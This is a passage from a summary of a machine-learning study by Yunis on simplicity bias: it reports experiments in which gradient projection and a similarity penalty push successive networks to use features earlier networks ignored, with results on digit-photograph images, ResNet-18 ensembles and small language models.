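To see which half of the image a network used, Yunis swapped either the digit or the photograph for one from the other class and kept the label. In the first rounds, swapping the digits produced almost 100% error and swapping the photographs changed nothing, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. In later rounds, swapping the digits had much less effect, while swapping the photographs raised the error above 70%. A network that used only the photograph and was normally right 70% of the time would have 70% error after that swap.

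The first-layer weights show why one round was not enough. In the first round, the two leading directions looked like detectors for the two digits. In later rounds, the network picked up finer and finer strokes in the digits, and it used the photographs only after most of the information in the digits was blocked. This supports the suspicion that OrthoP's second network still relied on the digit after one direction was removed.

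The recovered feature was much weaker than the original. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but error on new images rose as the networks came to rely on the photographs. Yunis also trained linear classifiers to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. Accuracy was 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% (±3.9 points) with networks from late rounds. The difference is small, and both figures are far below GoogLeNet's 95.4%, though fully connected networks are also poorly suited to photographs.

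Two comparisons help identify what made the difference. When Yunis treated each layer's gradient as one long vector and made it perpendicular to earlier directions, the networks did not learn to use the photographs. A vector with so many entries can be made perpendicular with a trivial change. Training with Muon and no projection also failed, although Muon gives weak directions more weight than gradient descent does. In these data the digit always predicts the label correctly, so a network can reach almost zero loss without using the photographs.

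The projection method did not help on a larger problem. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features to recognise the 100 classes in another data set, CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 29.8% for ordinary ensembles and 30.4% for ensembles trained with projection. The networks in a projected ensemble were about as similar to one another as those in an ordinary one. Yunis suggests that the networks trained with projection relearned the same features in a different arrangement, which can satisfy the projection without adding information.

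A direct penalty on similarity worked better. It raises the loss when a new network and an earlier one represent the same pairs of examples as similar, even if their features are arranged differently. Ensembles trained with this penalty reached 35.7%. This test measures how useful the features are for a new task, so it does not show whether the networks recovered any particular ignored feature. The penalty did not improve ensembles of small language models, whose loss on text from a different source was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it.
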